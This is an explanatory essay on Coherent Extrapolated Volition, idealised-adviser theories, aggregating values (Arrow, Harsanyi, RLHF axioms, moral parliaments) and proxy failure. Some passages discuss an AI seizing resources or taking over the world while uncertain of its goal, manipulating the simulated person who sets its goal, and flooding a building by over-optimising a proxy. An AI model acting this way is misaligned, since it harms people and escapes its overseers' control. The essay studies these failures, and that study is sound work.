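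CEV makes larger changes of the same kind. The AI gives the modelled person more knowledge, ideally everything the AI knows. It also lets them consider more arguments. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family, for example, might give it up after a long discussion of what revenge does to societies. Finally, the AI gives them more self-knowledge. A man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes may believe he does it out of kindness, and lose interest when a printout of his emotions shows how bitter he is towards people who wear them.

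The 2004 formula defines people's volition as what they would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The clause about the people we wish we were matters most. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. An AI could side with the addict's wish to stop for the same reason, if reflection would strengthen that wish but not the craving.

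The clause about growing up together is there because people form their views around other people. A model of what Fred would conclude alone would leave out the influences that make people kinder.

People have long used claims about what someone would want after reflection as an excuse for bossing them about. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should stop extrapolating Fred's wishes once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people predict each other badly and enjoy meddling. He does not apply that rule to a superintelligence. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was lethal, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, he thinks the genie would have done something close to murder.

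### Spread, muddle and distance

The paper has three terms for the ways an extrapolation can go wrong, which Yudkowsky called ad hoc and expected to replace.

Spread is unpredictability. Your volition about bananas is spread if there is a 30% chance that you will want one tomorrow and the AI can't work out what that depends on. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as someone explained it, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious, as with Fred's change of heart about Steve. At a long distance, you would not understand the wish at all, so it would not outrage or annoy you.

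All three weaken the case for acting on an extrapolated wish, and they do so more when the action would make something happen than when it would prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

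He changed his mind about the status of these rules within two days of writing them down, and left both versions in the paper. CEV was meant only as a starting point. Its main purpose was to work out what people would want in its place, and built-in rules about caution might make a better replacement too hard to adopt. He kept the rule that a young AI must not guess. When spread and muddle are too great, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down.

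This kind of procedure places fewer requirements on human values than a utility function does. Even if a person's considered wishes rank very few of the possible futures, the AI can still act on those rankings.

### When the answers do not hang together

Arbital gives two replies to the worry that extrapolation will produce incoherent answers. If the answers are incoherent on some matters, the AI should leave those matters alone. For example, it would stop a paperclip maximiser from destroying people, because they coherently object to that, but would let them choose their own pizza toppings. If the answers are incoherent on everything, so that people do not even turn out to object to the paperclip maximiser, someone has probably defined "extrapolate" in a silly way and should reconsider the definition. They should avoid revising it too many times, because after a dozen attempts the definition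 that passes inspection is likely to be the first one whose flaws nobody can see.

Under the second reply, total incoherence could almost never count as a discovery about people, because it would always count first as a fault in the definition. Arbital allows that every reasonable definition might fail. People would then need some other idea of what helping is, but even that idea would not include handing someone juice that they don't know is poisoned. The example shows convincingly that some wishes survive almost any idealisation, but it leaves open whether there are enough of them to guide a machine that is remaking the world.

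The pizza eater whose preferences run in a circle gets similar treatment. Arbital suggests several ways to help:

- Offer all three toppings at once and serve whichever the eater picks.
- Measure which one the eater would enjoy most.
- Let the eater choose, and make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.
- Work out what the eater would ask for after learning about the circle, and go back to one of the other methods if the answer depends on how someone explains it.

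If a person's preferences among pizzas run in a circle, no utility function fits them, but the person can still be helped. It seems absurd for an AI to refuse to help for that reason, or to serve its own favourite instead. It could let the person choose or measure which pizza they enjoy most. These methods can disagree, though with pizza it hardly matters which one the AI uses. It matters more if the circle runs through freedom, safety and comfort, because letting the person choose already favours freedom and measuring enjoyment already favours comfort.

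Doing nothing is less neutral for a superintelligence than for a friend. If people's considered wishes about living for a thousand years turned out to be incoherent, an AI that held back for that reason would be letting everyone die at the usual age when it could have prevented those deaths.

In 2004 Yudkowsky described CEV as what the first superintelligence should start from. Arbital says that it is far too hard for a first attempt, for three reasons. An AI with an open-ended mission is more dangerous than one with a limited task. The goal is also self-referential, because the AI has to work out how people would want it to extrapolate them. Finally, phrases such as "know more" are so loaded that designers would first need an AI that reliably understands what they mean by them. Arbital therefore recommends first building an AI for a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and keeping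 CEV for the second AI.

### Ideal advisers and their critics

Philosophers had been defining the good in terms of idealised people for half a century before CEV. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt's 1979 version defines a rational desire as one that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

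In 1986 Peter Railton made the adviser a fully informed version of the person advised. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the adviser would want for the ordinary person, which may differ from what the adviser would want for himself. Someone who knows every street in a city doesn't need a map, but would want his uninformed self to carry one.

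Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents Yudkowsky's theory that what is right, as a person uses the word, is whatever would result from extrapolating the mind they have now. It lists Railton's theory among the closest relatives. A pill that made you think it right to murder children would not make the murders right, just as a pill that made you miscount the apples on a table would not change how many there were. On this theory, if an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist who approves of his own conversion, his approval counts for nothing unless the Bob who existed beforehand would have reached it by good reasoning. An AI applying the theory therefore has to distinguish valid arguments from stimuli that merely change minds, such as a spinning pattern on a screen that hacks the brain. Arbital would draw that distinction using standards that the person would endorse.

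David Sobel asked in 1994 how anyone could become informed enough to compare all the lives open to them. The adviser could read reports of what each life is like, but a description may not convey an experience to someone who has never had anything like it. The adviser could instead live each life in turn, but the earlier lives would alter the experience of the later ones. Part of what it is like to live in an Amish community may be never having known the alternatives, and an adviser who remembers a dozen other lives can't have that experience. To avoid this, the adviser might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But nothing guarantees that someone with all those memories would be sane or judge the lives fairly.

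Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each raised related doubts in 1995. What someone can appreciate depends on their temperament. The traits that let one person love a contemplative life may prevent them from seeing what others find in a competitive one, so a mind able to appreciate everything might have no particular person's outlook. If so, it would be a stranger to Lonnie, and it is hard to see why he should take a stranger's wishes as a guide to his own good.

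Sobel also suggested that the adviser might see the ordinary person much as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. A reader commenting on Arbital's CEV page proposed avoiding this by limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. Such an adviser would see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know ways to improve their life.

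The objection about comparing lives is strongest against a theory on which a person's whole good depends on one all-knowing judge. An AI needs no such judge to fetch lemonade or to refuse to help Fred kill Steve. Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation both overlook the very different roles it can play. An AI could use it to correct mistakes about how to get what a person already wants, and Sobel's argument leaves most of that use intact. An AI could also use it to settle what the person should want from life, though different informed versions of the person may disagree about this. Even then, the AI could look for conclusions that several partial judges share, including one who loves contemplation and another who loves competition.

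Taking distance into account partly answers the objection about strangers. An AI could give much more weight to an adviser the person can understand than to one they can't, or it could idealise the person in small steps, with each version approving the next. But small steps can still add up to a large change, as they did when the self-torturer turned up his dial.

People also can't simply inspect the result and decide whether to trust it. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine and are appalled that the future it has chosen contains no glorious deaths in battle. They may reject moral progress if they look at the outcome, but if they don't look, an error in their program could turn the world into paperclips. The suggested compromise lets one person look and answer only "proceed" or "stop".

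### When the order of the arguments matters

So far the adviser has been one definite person, though a strange one. But a person might reach different conclusions from the same arguments depending on which they heard first.

Suppose Anna is deciding whether to spend her life in a machine that would give her blissful illusions. Let $x$ be the weight she gives to how her life feels, and $1-x$ the weight she gives to being in touch with reality. She starts at $x = 0.5$ and will enter the machine if $x$ ends up above 0.5. She has two arguments to hear, and each can change $x$ once.

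The comfort argument is that only how a person's life feels can matter to them. It raises $x$ by 0.2, but she finds it plausible only if $x$ is already at least 0.4. The reality argument is that nobody would choose to be happily deceived. It lowers $x$ by 0.2, but she finds it plausible only if $x$ is at most 0.6.

| What happens | Start | After one argument | After both | Enters the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
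| Comfort argument first | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Reality argument first | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
| Reality argument first, on a tiring day | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Yes |

If she hears the comfort argument first, her weight moves to 0.7, where the reality argument no longer affects it. If she hears the reality argument first, her weight moves to 0.3, and the comfort argument then fails. Hearing everything again changes neither result. On the tiring day, exhaustion temporarily adds 0.15 to her starting weight, so she dismisses the reality argument, and the comfort argument then moves her to 0.85. After a night's sleep she drops back to 0.7, which is still too high for the reality argument to work, so one day's tiredness has permanently changed where she ends up.

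We can't decide between the two Annas by giving them more ordinary information, because they have heard the same arguments. Each can also approve of the order in which she heard them, since it led her to her current beliefs. The case has some experimental support, since reading arguments for and against their Allais choices moved some people in each direction.

The two Annas might come to agree if they learned about each other. If each is disturbed to find that the order of the arguments determined her view, she might go back to 0.5 and weigh them side by side. They would then agree that the case is evenly balanced. But either might just as easily decide that she was lucky to hear the better argument first.

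An AI can deal with path dependence by running the reflection in many orders and moods and acting only on what nearly all the results have in common. Both Annas would want to avoid poisoned juice. Since they disagree about the machine, the AI should neither put Anna in it nor destroy it. This is how Yudkowsky handles spread, and it is the best answer so far. But it leaves disputed questions unsettled, which is a problem when they are important and somebody has to decide them.

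The definition of CEV has a similar problem, because different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. Yudkowsky responded "okay. Whatever" and asked only that the result be a nice place to live. That is fine if every endpoint is good, but it is less comforting to the Anna who thinks the other Anna has wasted her life.

### What authority the idealised self has

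Anna's two endpoints would not be a problem if something made one of them the right one. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) looked for such a thing and did not find it. He criticises the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value.

The most natural standard is what a person would want if they knew all the facts. No human brain could hold them all, so Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, computing something that the ordinary Joe has no concept for and that probably isn't conscious. Galaxy Joe says that choosing a field of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously grave mistake. He may see something precious that his ordinary self can't, or he may have become the equivalent of a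 paperclip maximiser, and Carlsmith can't find a fact that would settle which is true.

The same doubt arises about less exotic influences. A novel might contain no false statements or bad logic and still reliably turn altruists into egoists. An altruist would regard it as brainwashing before reading it and as an education afterwards. If someone persuaded us that two and two make five, we could check the answer. We can't check the reader's new values this way, because on this view the idealised person's values are what make the answer correct.

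It is hard to let each person's own standards determine which influences count, because people's present standards conflict and people can be mistaken about them. Using the standards they would have after idealisation is circular, like asking a group to choose a voting method by using the best voting method. The idealised self's approval of the process does not help either, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips may approve of the brainwashing.

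Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He wrote that you can't ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because the question uses the word it is supposed to define. But you can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then use the answer in the next round. This avoids the circular definition but doesn't settle the order in which Anna should learn things.

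Adding more checks to the reflection process doesn't settle what a person would want. Carlsmith imagines letting ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step, then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years. Any process he can specify might contain a mistake that a longer one would catch.

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that many different ways of idealising a person might produce the same values. Even if the results didn't fully agree, they would probably share some patterns. For example, hardly any plausible idealised version of Carlsmith would devote its life to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Where the versions disagree, he might tolerate the vagueness, as we do about exactly who counts as bald.

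Deferring to whatever people would agree on after reflection is a safe bet for someone who has no firm views yet. If reflection converges, they gain by following it, and if it doesn't, no answer was better than another and they lose nothing. Some people argue that it is a safe bet in general, but someone who already cares deeply about honesty can lose a great deal by deferring to a process that happens to end in contempt for it.

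Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has automatic authority over a real one. People can be wrong about how to get what they value, but it is up to them how far to trust imagined versions of themselves. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith's answer was that the friend could reject that self and the parts of himself that led to it. On this view, some of a person's values do not exist until the person chooses them.

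If Carlsmith is right, an AI with a perfect model of Anna could predict both of her endpoints and still be unable to find out which one she should be held to, because that depends on a choice she hasn't yet made. It could show her both and let her choose, but this would also influence her, and she might choose differently if she saw them in the other order. CEV's limited ambitions make this less of a problem, because an AI that acts only on what Anna's plausible future selves share doesn't need any one of them to have authority. Its designers still have to decide which selves are plausible.

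### Turning reflection into a program

CEV is an example of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a way of finding the right values instead of a list of them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that some approach of this kind is more or less the only option, since people would want an AI to revise its moral beliefs in the light of new evidence and ideas. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the aim in one line, where $w$ is a possible world:

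$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after an idealised process of reflection.}$$

The AI then takes the action with the highest expected $U$.

A computer cannot evaluate the words on the right. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to replace them with a precise definition. The definition starts with detailed recordings of a person's brain and specifies a search through possible programs for a model that explains the recordings. It then places this simulated person in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power, where they can think for as long as they like, create companions and build whatever tools they need. At the end they output a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

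An AI can affect the output of a fixed program because the people inside the program have enough computing power to simulate the AI, see what it does, and set the number the program outputs accordingly. The program would be far too large to run, but the AI only has to reason about what it would produce, much as someone can be confident that a thoughtful judge would condemn torture without simulating the judge's brain.

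Christiano claimed that this was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. Readers discussing his post *formalizing value extrapolation* soon looked for less obvious ways the goal could lead to something terrible.

One reader objected that a simulated person locked in a box for life to answer a moral question may, after ten years, be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would first create a very pleasant place to live and some company. But this brings back Anna's problem on a larger scale, because the person has to build a world from nothing, and small early choices could change all the later ones. They might also create an irresistible pleasure and never get round to the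 question. Another reader thought that founding a society of simulated people, keeping it productive and stopping its values from drifting was far too much to ask of one person.

The simulated person would also notice the infinitely powerful computer and infer that their situation is hypothetical. That might change how much they think hypothetical people matter, which is a strange influence on someone deciding what should happen to real people.

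Another difficulty is whether the AI could understand its goal. Suppose that the definition contains no brain recordings, only a scrambled code computed from them. The code identifies the recordings uniquely, but no feasible calculation can recover them from it. The program has to search for the recordings that match and then carry on as before. This is mathematically the same goal, with the same person giving the same answers, but an AI that studied only the definition could not work out that torture is bad. *formalizing value extrapolation* outlines a reply, which is that the AI could learn what the definition implies by watching people or asking them. The AI would have to understand enough about the definition to see that this was relevant, and Christiano later described its ability to reason about the definition as a basic concern.

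The AI might also try to influence the simulated person into choosing a goal that is easy to satisfy. Readers suggested that the program should take no input from the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the plan for the people inside the program to watch the AI and score it. They would have to put off watching until they had worked out how to do it safely.

Until the AI has worked out what the simulated person would want, it acts without knowing its own values. It might seize resources first, or use up most of the universe on the calculation. One reader was not very worried about this, because an AI able to see that taking over the world would serve its goal could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. He was more worried that, with realistic computing power, the AI would never manage to do anything.

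## Combining the values of different people

Even if an AI could work out what every person would want after reflection, and every answer were perfectly coherent, it would still have to combine about eight billion answers into one aim. A group's preferences can be incoherent even when each member's preferences are coherent, and this can happen with only three people.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
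|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Freedom | Safety | Comfort |
| Beth | Safety | Comfort | Freedom |
| Chen | Comfort | Freedom | Safety |

Two of the three people prefer freedom to safety, two prefer safety to comfort, and two prefer comfort to freedom. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner up against the third, the third option always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome.

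### Rankings alone are not enough

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes four conditions that a method of combining rankings might be expected to meet:

- It works whatever coherent rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.
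- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method that always produces a coherent group ranking meets all four conditions. Majority voting meets them but sometimes produces a circle instead of a ranking. Other methods always produce a ranking but break one of the conditions. In the Borda count, for example, each person gives two points to their first choice out of three, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two people move C to the bottom, giving B, A, C, then A beats B by 8 points to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. An AI that used this method to compare two futures could get a different answer depending on which other futures it had listed.

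Arrow's theorem assumes the method uses only each person's ranking of the options, not how much they care. If comfort mattered enormously to Chen and the other two barely minded, most people would say the group should choose comfort. Arrow excluded this information because he thought comparing one person's utility with another's "has no meaning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen replied that a planner may be justified in using information about how much people care.

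John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 also takes account of people's preferences about gambles. Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of gambles meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the moral ranking of gambles that affect everybody does too. He also assumed that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, and that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. He proved that the moral ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's utilities.

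Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof using fruit as an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 on each of their scales. Suppose an apple scores 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry 0.5 for Bob. On the moral scale, giving each of them a banana scores 1 and giving each a coconut scores 0. Let $w$ be the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and $v$ the moral value of the reverse.

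Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each of them has the same chances in both, so the tosses are equally good. An apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana, so giving her an apple and Bob a coconut is worth $0.6w$. Giving Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut is likewise worth $0.5v$. If $x$ is the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, then

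$$\tfrac{1}{2}x = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5v), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 0.6w + 0.5v.$$

The theorem leaves $w$ and $v$ unspecified, except that they add up to 1. The better way to share out one banana and one coconut between Ann and Bob depends entirely on which weight is larger. Their own preferences can't determine the weights, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Somebody has to judge whether getting a banana instead of a coconut does more for Ann than for Bob, which is the kind of comparison Arrow thought meaningless.

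Harsanyi's assumptions also rule out some ideas about fairness. If $w$ and $v$ are equal, the assumptions imply that tossing a coin for the banana is no better than handing it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a chance, and for this reason the economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the moral ranking need not obey independence. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defends the theorem, arguing that the intuition in favour of a separate term for equality is less trustworthy than the axioms. As with the Allais choices, people who understand the conflict can disagree about whether to reject the axiom or the intuition.

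### How AI companies combine judgements now

Companies that train chatbots already combine many people's judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons how to score answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The standard reward model uses the same rule as the AI that inferred one woman's taste for coffee, which assumes that people usually pick the answer with the higher score but sometimes make mistakes. This assumption makes sense if everyone is guessing at the same truth, but it treats real disagreements about values as mistakes too.

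Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, checked this standard method against two conditions. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. If some ranking agrees with the majority about every pair of answers, the scores should produce that ranking whenever the model can do so. They proved that when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the method and a wide family of similar ones can violate both conditions.

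Let the two features in their counterexample be detail and warmth, both measured relative to answer C. Suppose 60% of people want more of both, and 40% want less detail and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Among A, B and C, people split 60–40 over every pair. The best fit therefore makes the step from C to B the same size as the step from B to A. Since A and B are equally warm, the steps can be equal only if the fit ignores warmth and scores answers on detail alone. D then scores below C, although everyone prefers D to C. The full counterexample also includes near-copies of the other answers, so that adding D hardly changes the weights.

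With no restriction on a reward model's scores, the standard method ranks answers as the Borda count does, which respects unanimous preferences but not always majorities. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that a more flexible model can still go against unanimous preferences when its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network. Changing the data worked better. If the comparisons are spread evenly over every direction in which answers can differ, and the differences are all the same size, even a weighted sum respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still go against a consistent majority.

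Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both of their conditions, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates them less often than the standard model. Collecting the data differently can also help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does follow majorities if a single person judges each comparison.

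These proofs rely on specially built examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Large groups are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy think the unanimity condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer that is worse on all three could still get a higher reward.

### The moral parliament

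In 2006 Nick Bostrom suggested a different way of combining values, which he developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. It was meant for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about vertebrates and want the linguine, 10 care about all animals and want the curry, and 20 object only to pork. If each group backed its favourite, the pie could win with 40 votes. But most delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose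 the clams, and nobody minds the curry much, so Newberry and Ord expect them to agree on the curry.

The delegates have a reason to compromise because they believe a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group's preferred option could then win, so it is worth making the group an offer. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates don't know that.

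Arbital proposes using this model in CEV, with delegates representing people's extrapolated wishes instead of moral theories. Delegates can use most of their influence on what matters most to them, so a small minority who cared strongly about animals could protect them if everyone else had little to gain from hurting them. Because everyone starts with the same influence, the model takes some account of how much people care without comparing one person's welfare with another's.

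The parliament still produces the same cycle if three equal groups of delegates have Ali's, Beth's and Chen's rankings and vote on two options at a time. Putting every decision into a single vote avoids the cycle. A superintelligence might be able to work through such a vote, though Newberry and Ord point out that a person never could.

### What a hateful minority could demand

Thomas Cederborg noticed that the imaginary lottery gives far too much power to anyone who wants others to suffer. If the delegates can't agree, it is as if the lottery picked one of them at random to be dictator. Suppose that 99% of people would use that power to create a future worth 1 to the majority, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to them. The lottery is then worth

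$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

A future in which the 1% own everything but leave everybody else unharmed is worth 0 to the majority. The lottery is worth −0.01 to them, so they would rather give the 1% everything than risk the lottery.

With a minority of 1%, this happens whenever the hell is more than 99 times as bad as the good future is good. If it were 50 times as bad, the lottery would be worth 0.49 to the majority, who would still lose about half the value of the good future.

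Cederborg's own post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes a nastier bargain, in which a few fanatics who want heretics to suffer as much as possible give up a small chance of the worst punishment for near certainty of a milder one. The heretics' delegates agree because they prefer the milder punishment to even a small chance of the worst. The milder punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can devise a far worse one.

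In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement it anyway. He kept the idea of acting on what extrapolated people agree on.

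Simply removing the lottery would let a 51% majority do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg would instead ignore any wish about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of it. This would take away the fanatics' power to harm others, but it is hard to define which wishes to ignore. For example, the wish to stop a slave owner from keeping slaves is also a wish about the slave owner, who would probably not approve of it, so the rule might exclude it.

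The objection matters only if the fanatics' hatred survives extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred's wish to kill Steve did not survive. But with eight billion people to extrapolate, it would be rash to build a procedure that is safe only if almost nobody keeps such hatred.

Arbital also considers the possibility that, even after reflection, 90% of people would happily own artificial people as slaves. The suggested safeguard is to use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result, without changing it. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's minds that would ignore everybody else if they had unchecked power. If the second result is also rejected, the AI shuts down. This makes the worst outcomes less likely by giving a small group a veto over everyone else.

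Whose values to include, and how to weight them, is also open to dispute. Arbital's proposal gives equal weight to every living person, partly because people might accept such a simple rule without fighting over it. A reader commenting on the page replied that there are many other options, such as including everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence. The reader added that equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

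### Whether informed people would agree

People wouldn't need to bargain like this if they came to the same conclusions once they were well informed. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that they probably won't agree closely enough to bring about a future near the best possible.

People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying desires matters will both support curing diseases. Given far greater powers, the first might turn lives into uniform bliss with hardly any desires to satisfy, which the second would find nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people who set off from the same spot in different directions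 and are still close together after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred miles.

They don't find past moral progress very reassuring either. The history that produced modern values also produced us, so we would probably approve of those values whether or not they were correct. Many advances also happened because the victims of an injustice organised against it. Chickens can't organise, and people could design digital servants who never complain.

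If there are objective moral truths, people might learn them and not care. If there are none, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect different people to reach the same values through reflection. Even two people who both became utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, from a vast range that includes many no human has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences seem too vague to settle such details. If something else did settle them, such as the strength of the arguments, it would probably persuade aliens too.

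This is a good argument against expecting people to agree on the best possible future. It is much weaker against a version of CEV that acts only where people agree, though that version might leave most of the future undecided.

According to the essay, trade is more promising. If most people want an ordinary pleasant society and a minority want as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Trade works less well between people who want similar things. For example, two groups who want the whole universe to worship different gods have little to offer each other. Threats could ruin trade, since someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care give them what they want. This is Cederborg's problem again, except that the people making the threats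 needn't want anyone to suffer.

How much people differ today is easier to measure. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave. Of these people, 49% asked for truthfulness, and less than a quarter asked for any other single value. Those who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing.

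The low percentages don't show that people disagree, because someone who didn't mention politeness may still want it. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who each wrote about 40 words on whatever came to mind. The clearest conflicts were over how human an AI should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-likeness, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Letting each user choose would remove some of this disagreement, and several participants asked for this, for example by saying that an AI should never sound human unless asked to. But users can't each set their own rules for what an AI may help with when the results affect other people.

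### Agreeing on a process instead

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes that human values don't define a "unique, static" target for AI. Different people and groups want conflicting things, and what they want changes over time, partly because of AI itself. For instance, Großmann suggests that people who deal with AI systems every day may gradually accept AIs acting more independently.

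Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people's values differ, and in 2025 they proposed aligning AI with principles from a fair process instead of with a fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but replies that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process.

Agreeing on a procedure for combining values can be easier than agreeing on the values themselves. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would want an AI programmed with the other's figure or with the average of the two, but they could agree to have it weigh the evidence by rules they both accept. People who disagree about religion or the treatment of animals might likewise accept a procedure, especially before anyone knows what result it will give.

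But scientists expect the evidence to favour one answer whoever examines it, whereas a procedure for combining values partly creates its answer. Majority voting lets a majority ban things that only a minority cares about. Bargaining gives better terms to those who have more, or who would lose less if talks failed. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that timing matters too, because some people would be satisfied with modest wealth if they bargained today, but would want ever more of the universe if they bargained after becoming very rich. A group that can predict these effects will argue for whichever procedure suits it, so the argument about fairness becomes another argument about values.

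Großmann's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. A target can be useful without being unique, as when nearly everybody would accept any of several policies. It doesn't have to be static either, if people can repeat the process as their views change. Ordinary politics depends on this, because voters who dislike a law can elect a government that repeals it. Gabriel and Keeling's proposal would be much safer with an AI that allowed the same kind of correction than with one that acted permanently on the first result.

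## Why a proxy fails under extreme optimisation

However people settle on an aim for an AI, the description they give it will be slightly wrong. Such a description usually works well enough when people choose among ordinary outcomes. An extreme optimiser looks for the outcome that scores best on that description, and that is often the one where the description is most wrong.

### Filling a cauldron

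*Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an AI to add water to a cauldron, expecting it to pour in about four buckets and stop, but the AI floods the building. The simplest explanation is that its utility function rose with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets scored higher than four.

Asking only for enough water does not prevent the flood. Suppose the AI scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so extra water does not raise the score. After pouring four buckets, the AI is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, but something might remove the water, or part of the AI might have malfunctioned. By building more machines that keep refilling the cauldron, it can raise the probability to 99.99%. Its expected utility equals this probability, so it builds the machines. It does so even if they flood the floor, because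 the utility function gives no weight to keeping the floor dry.

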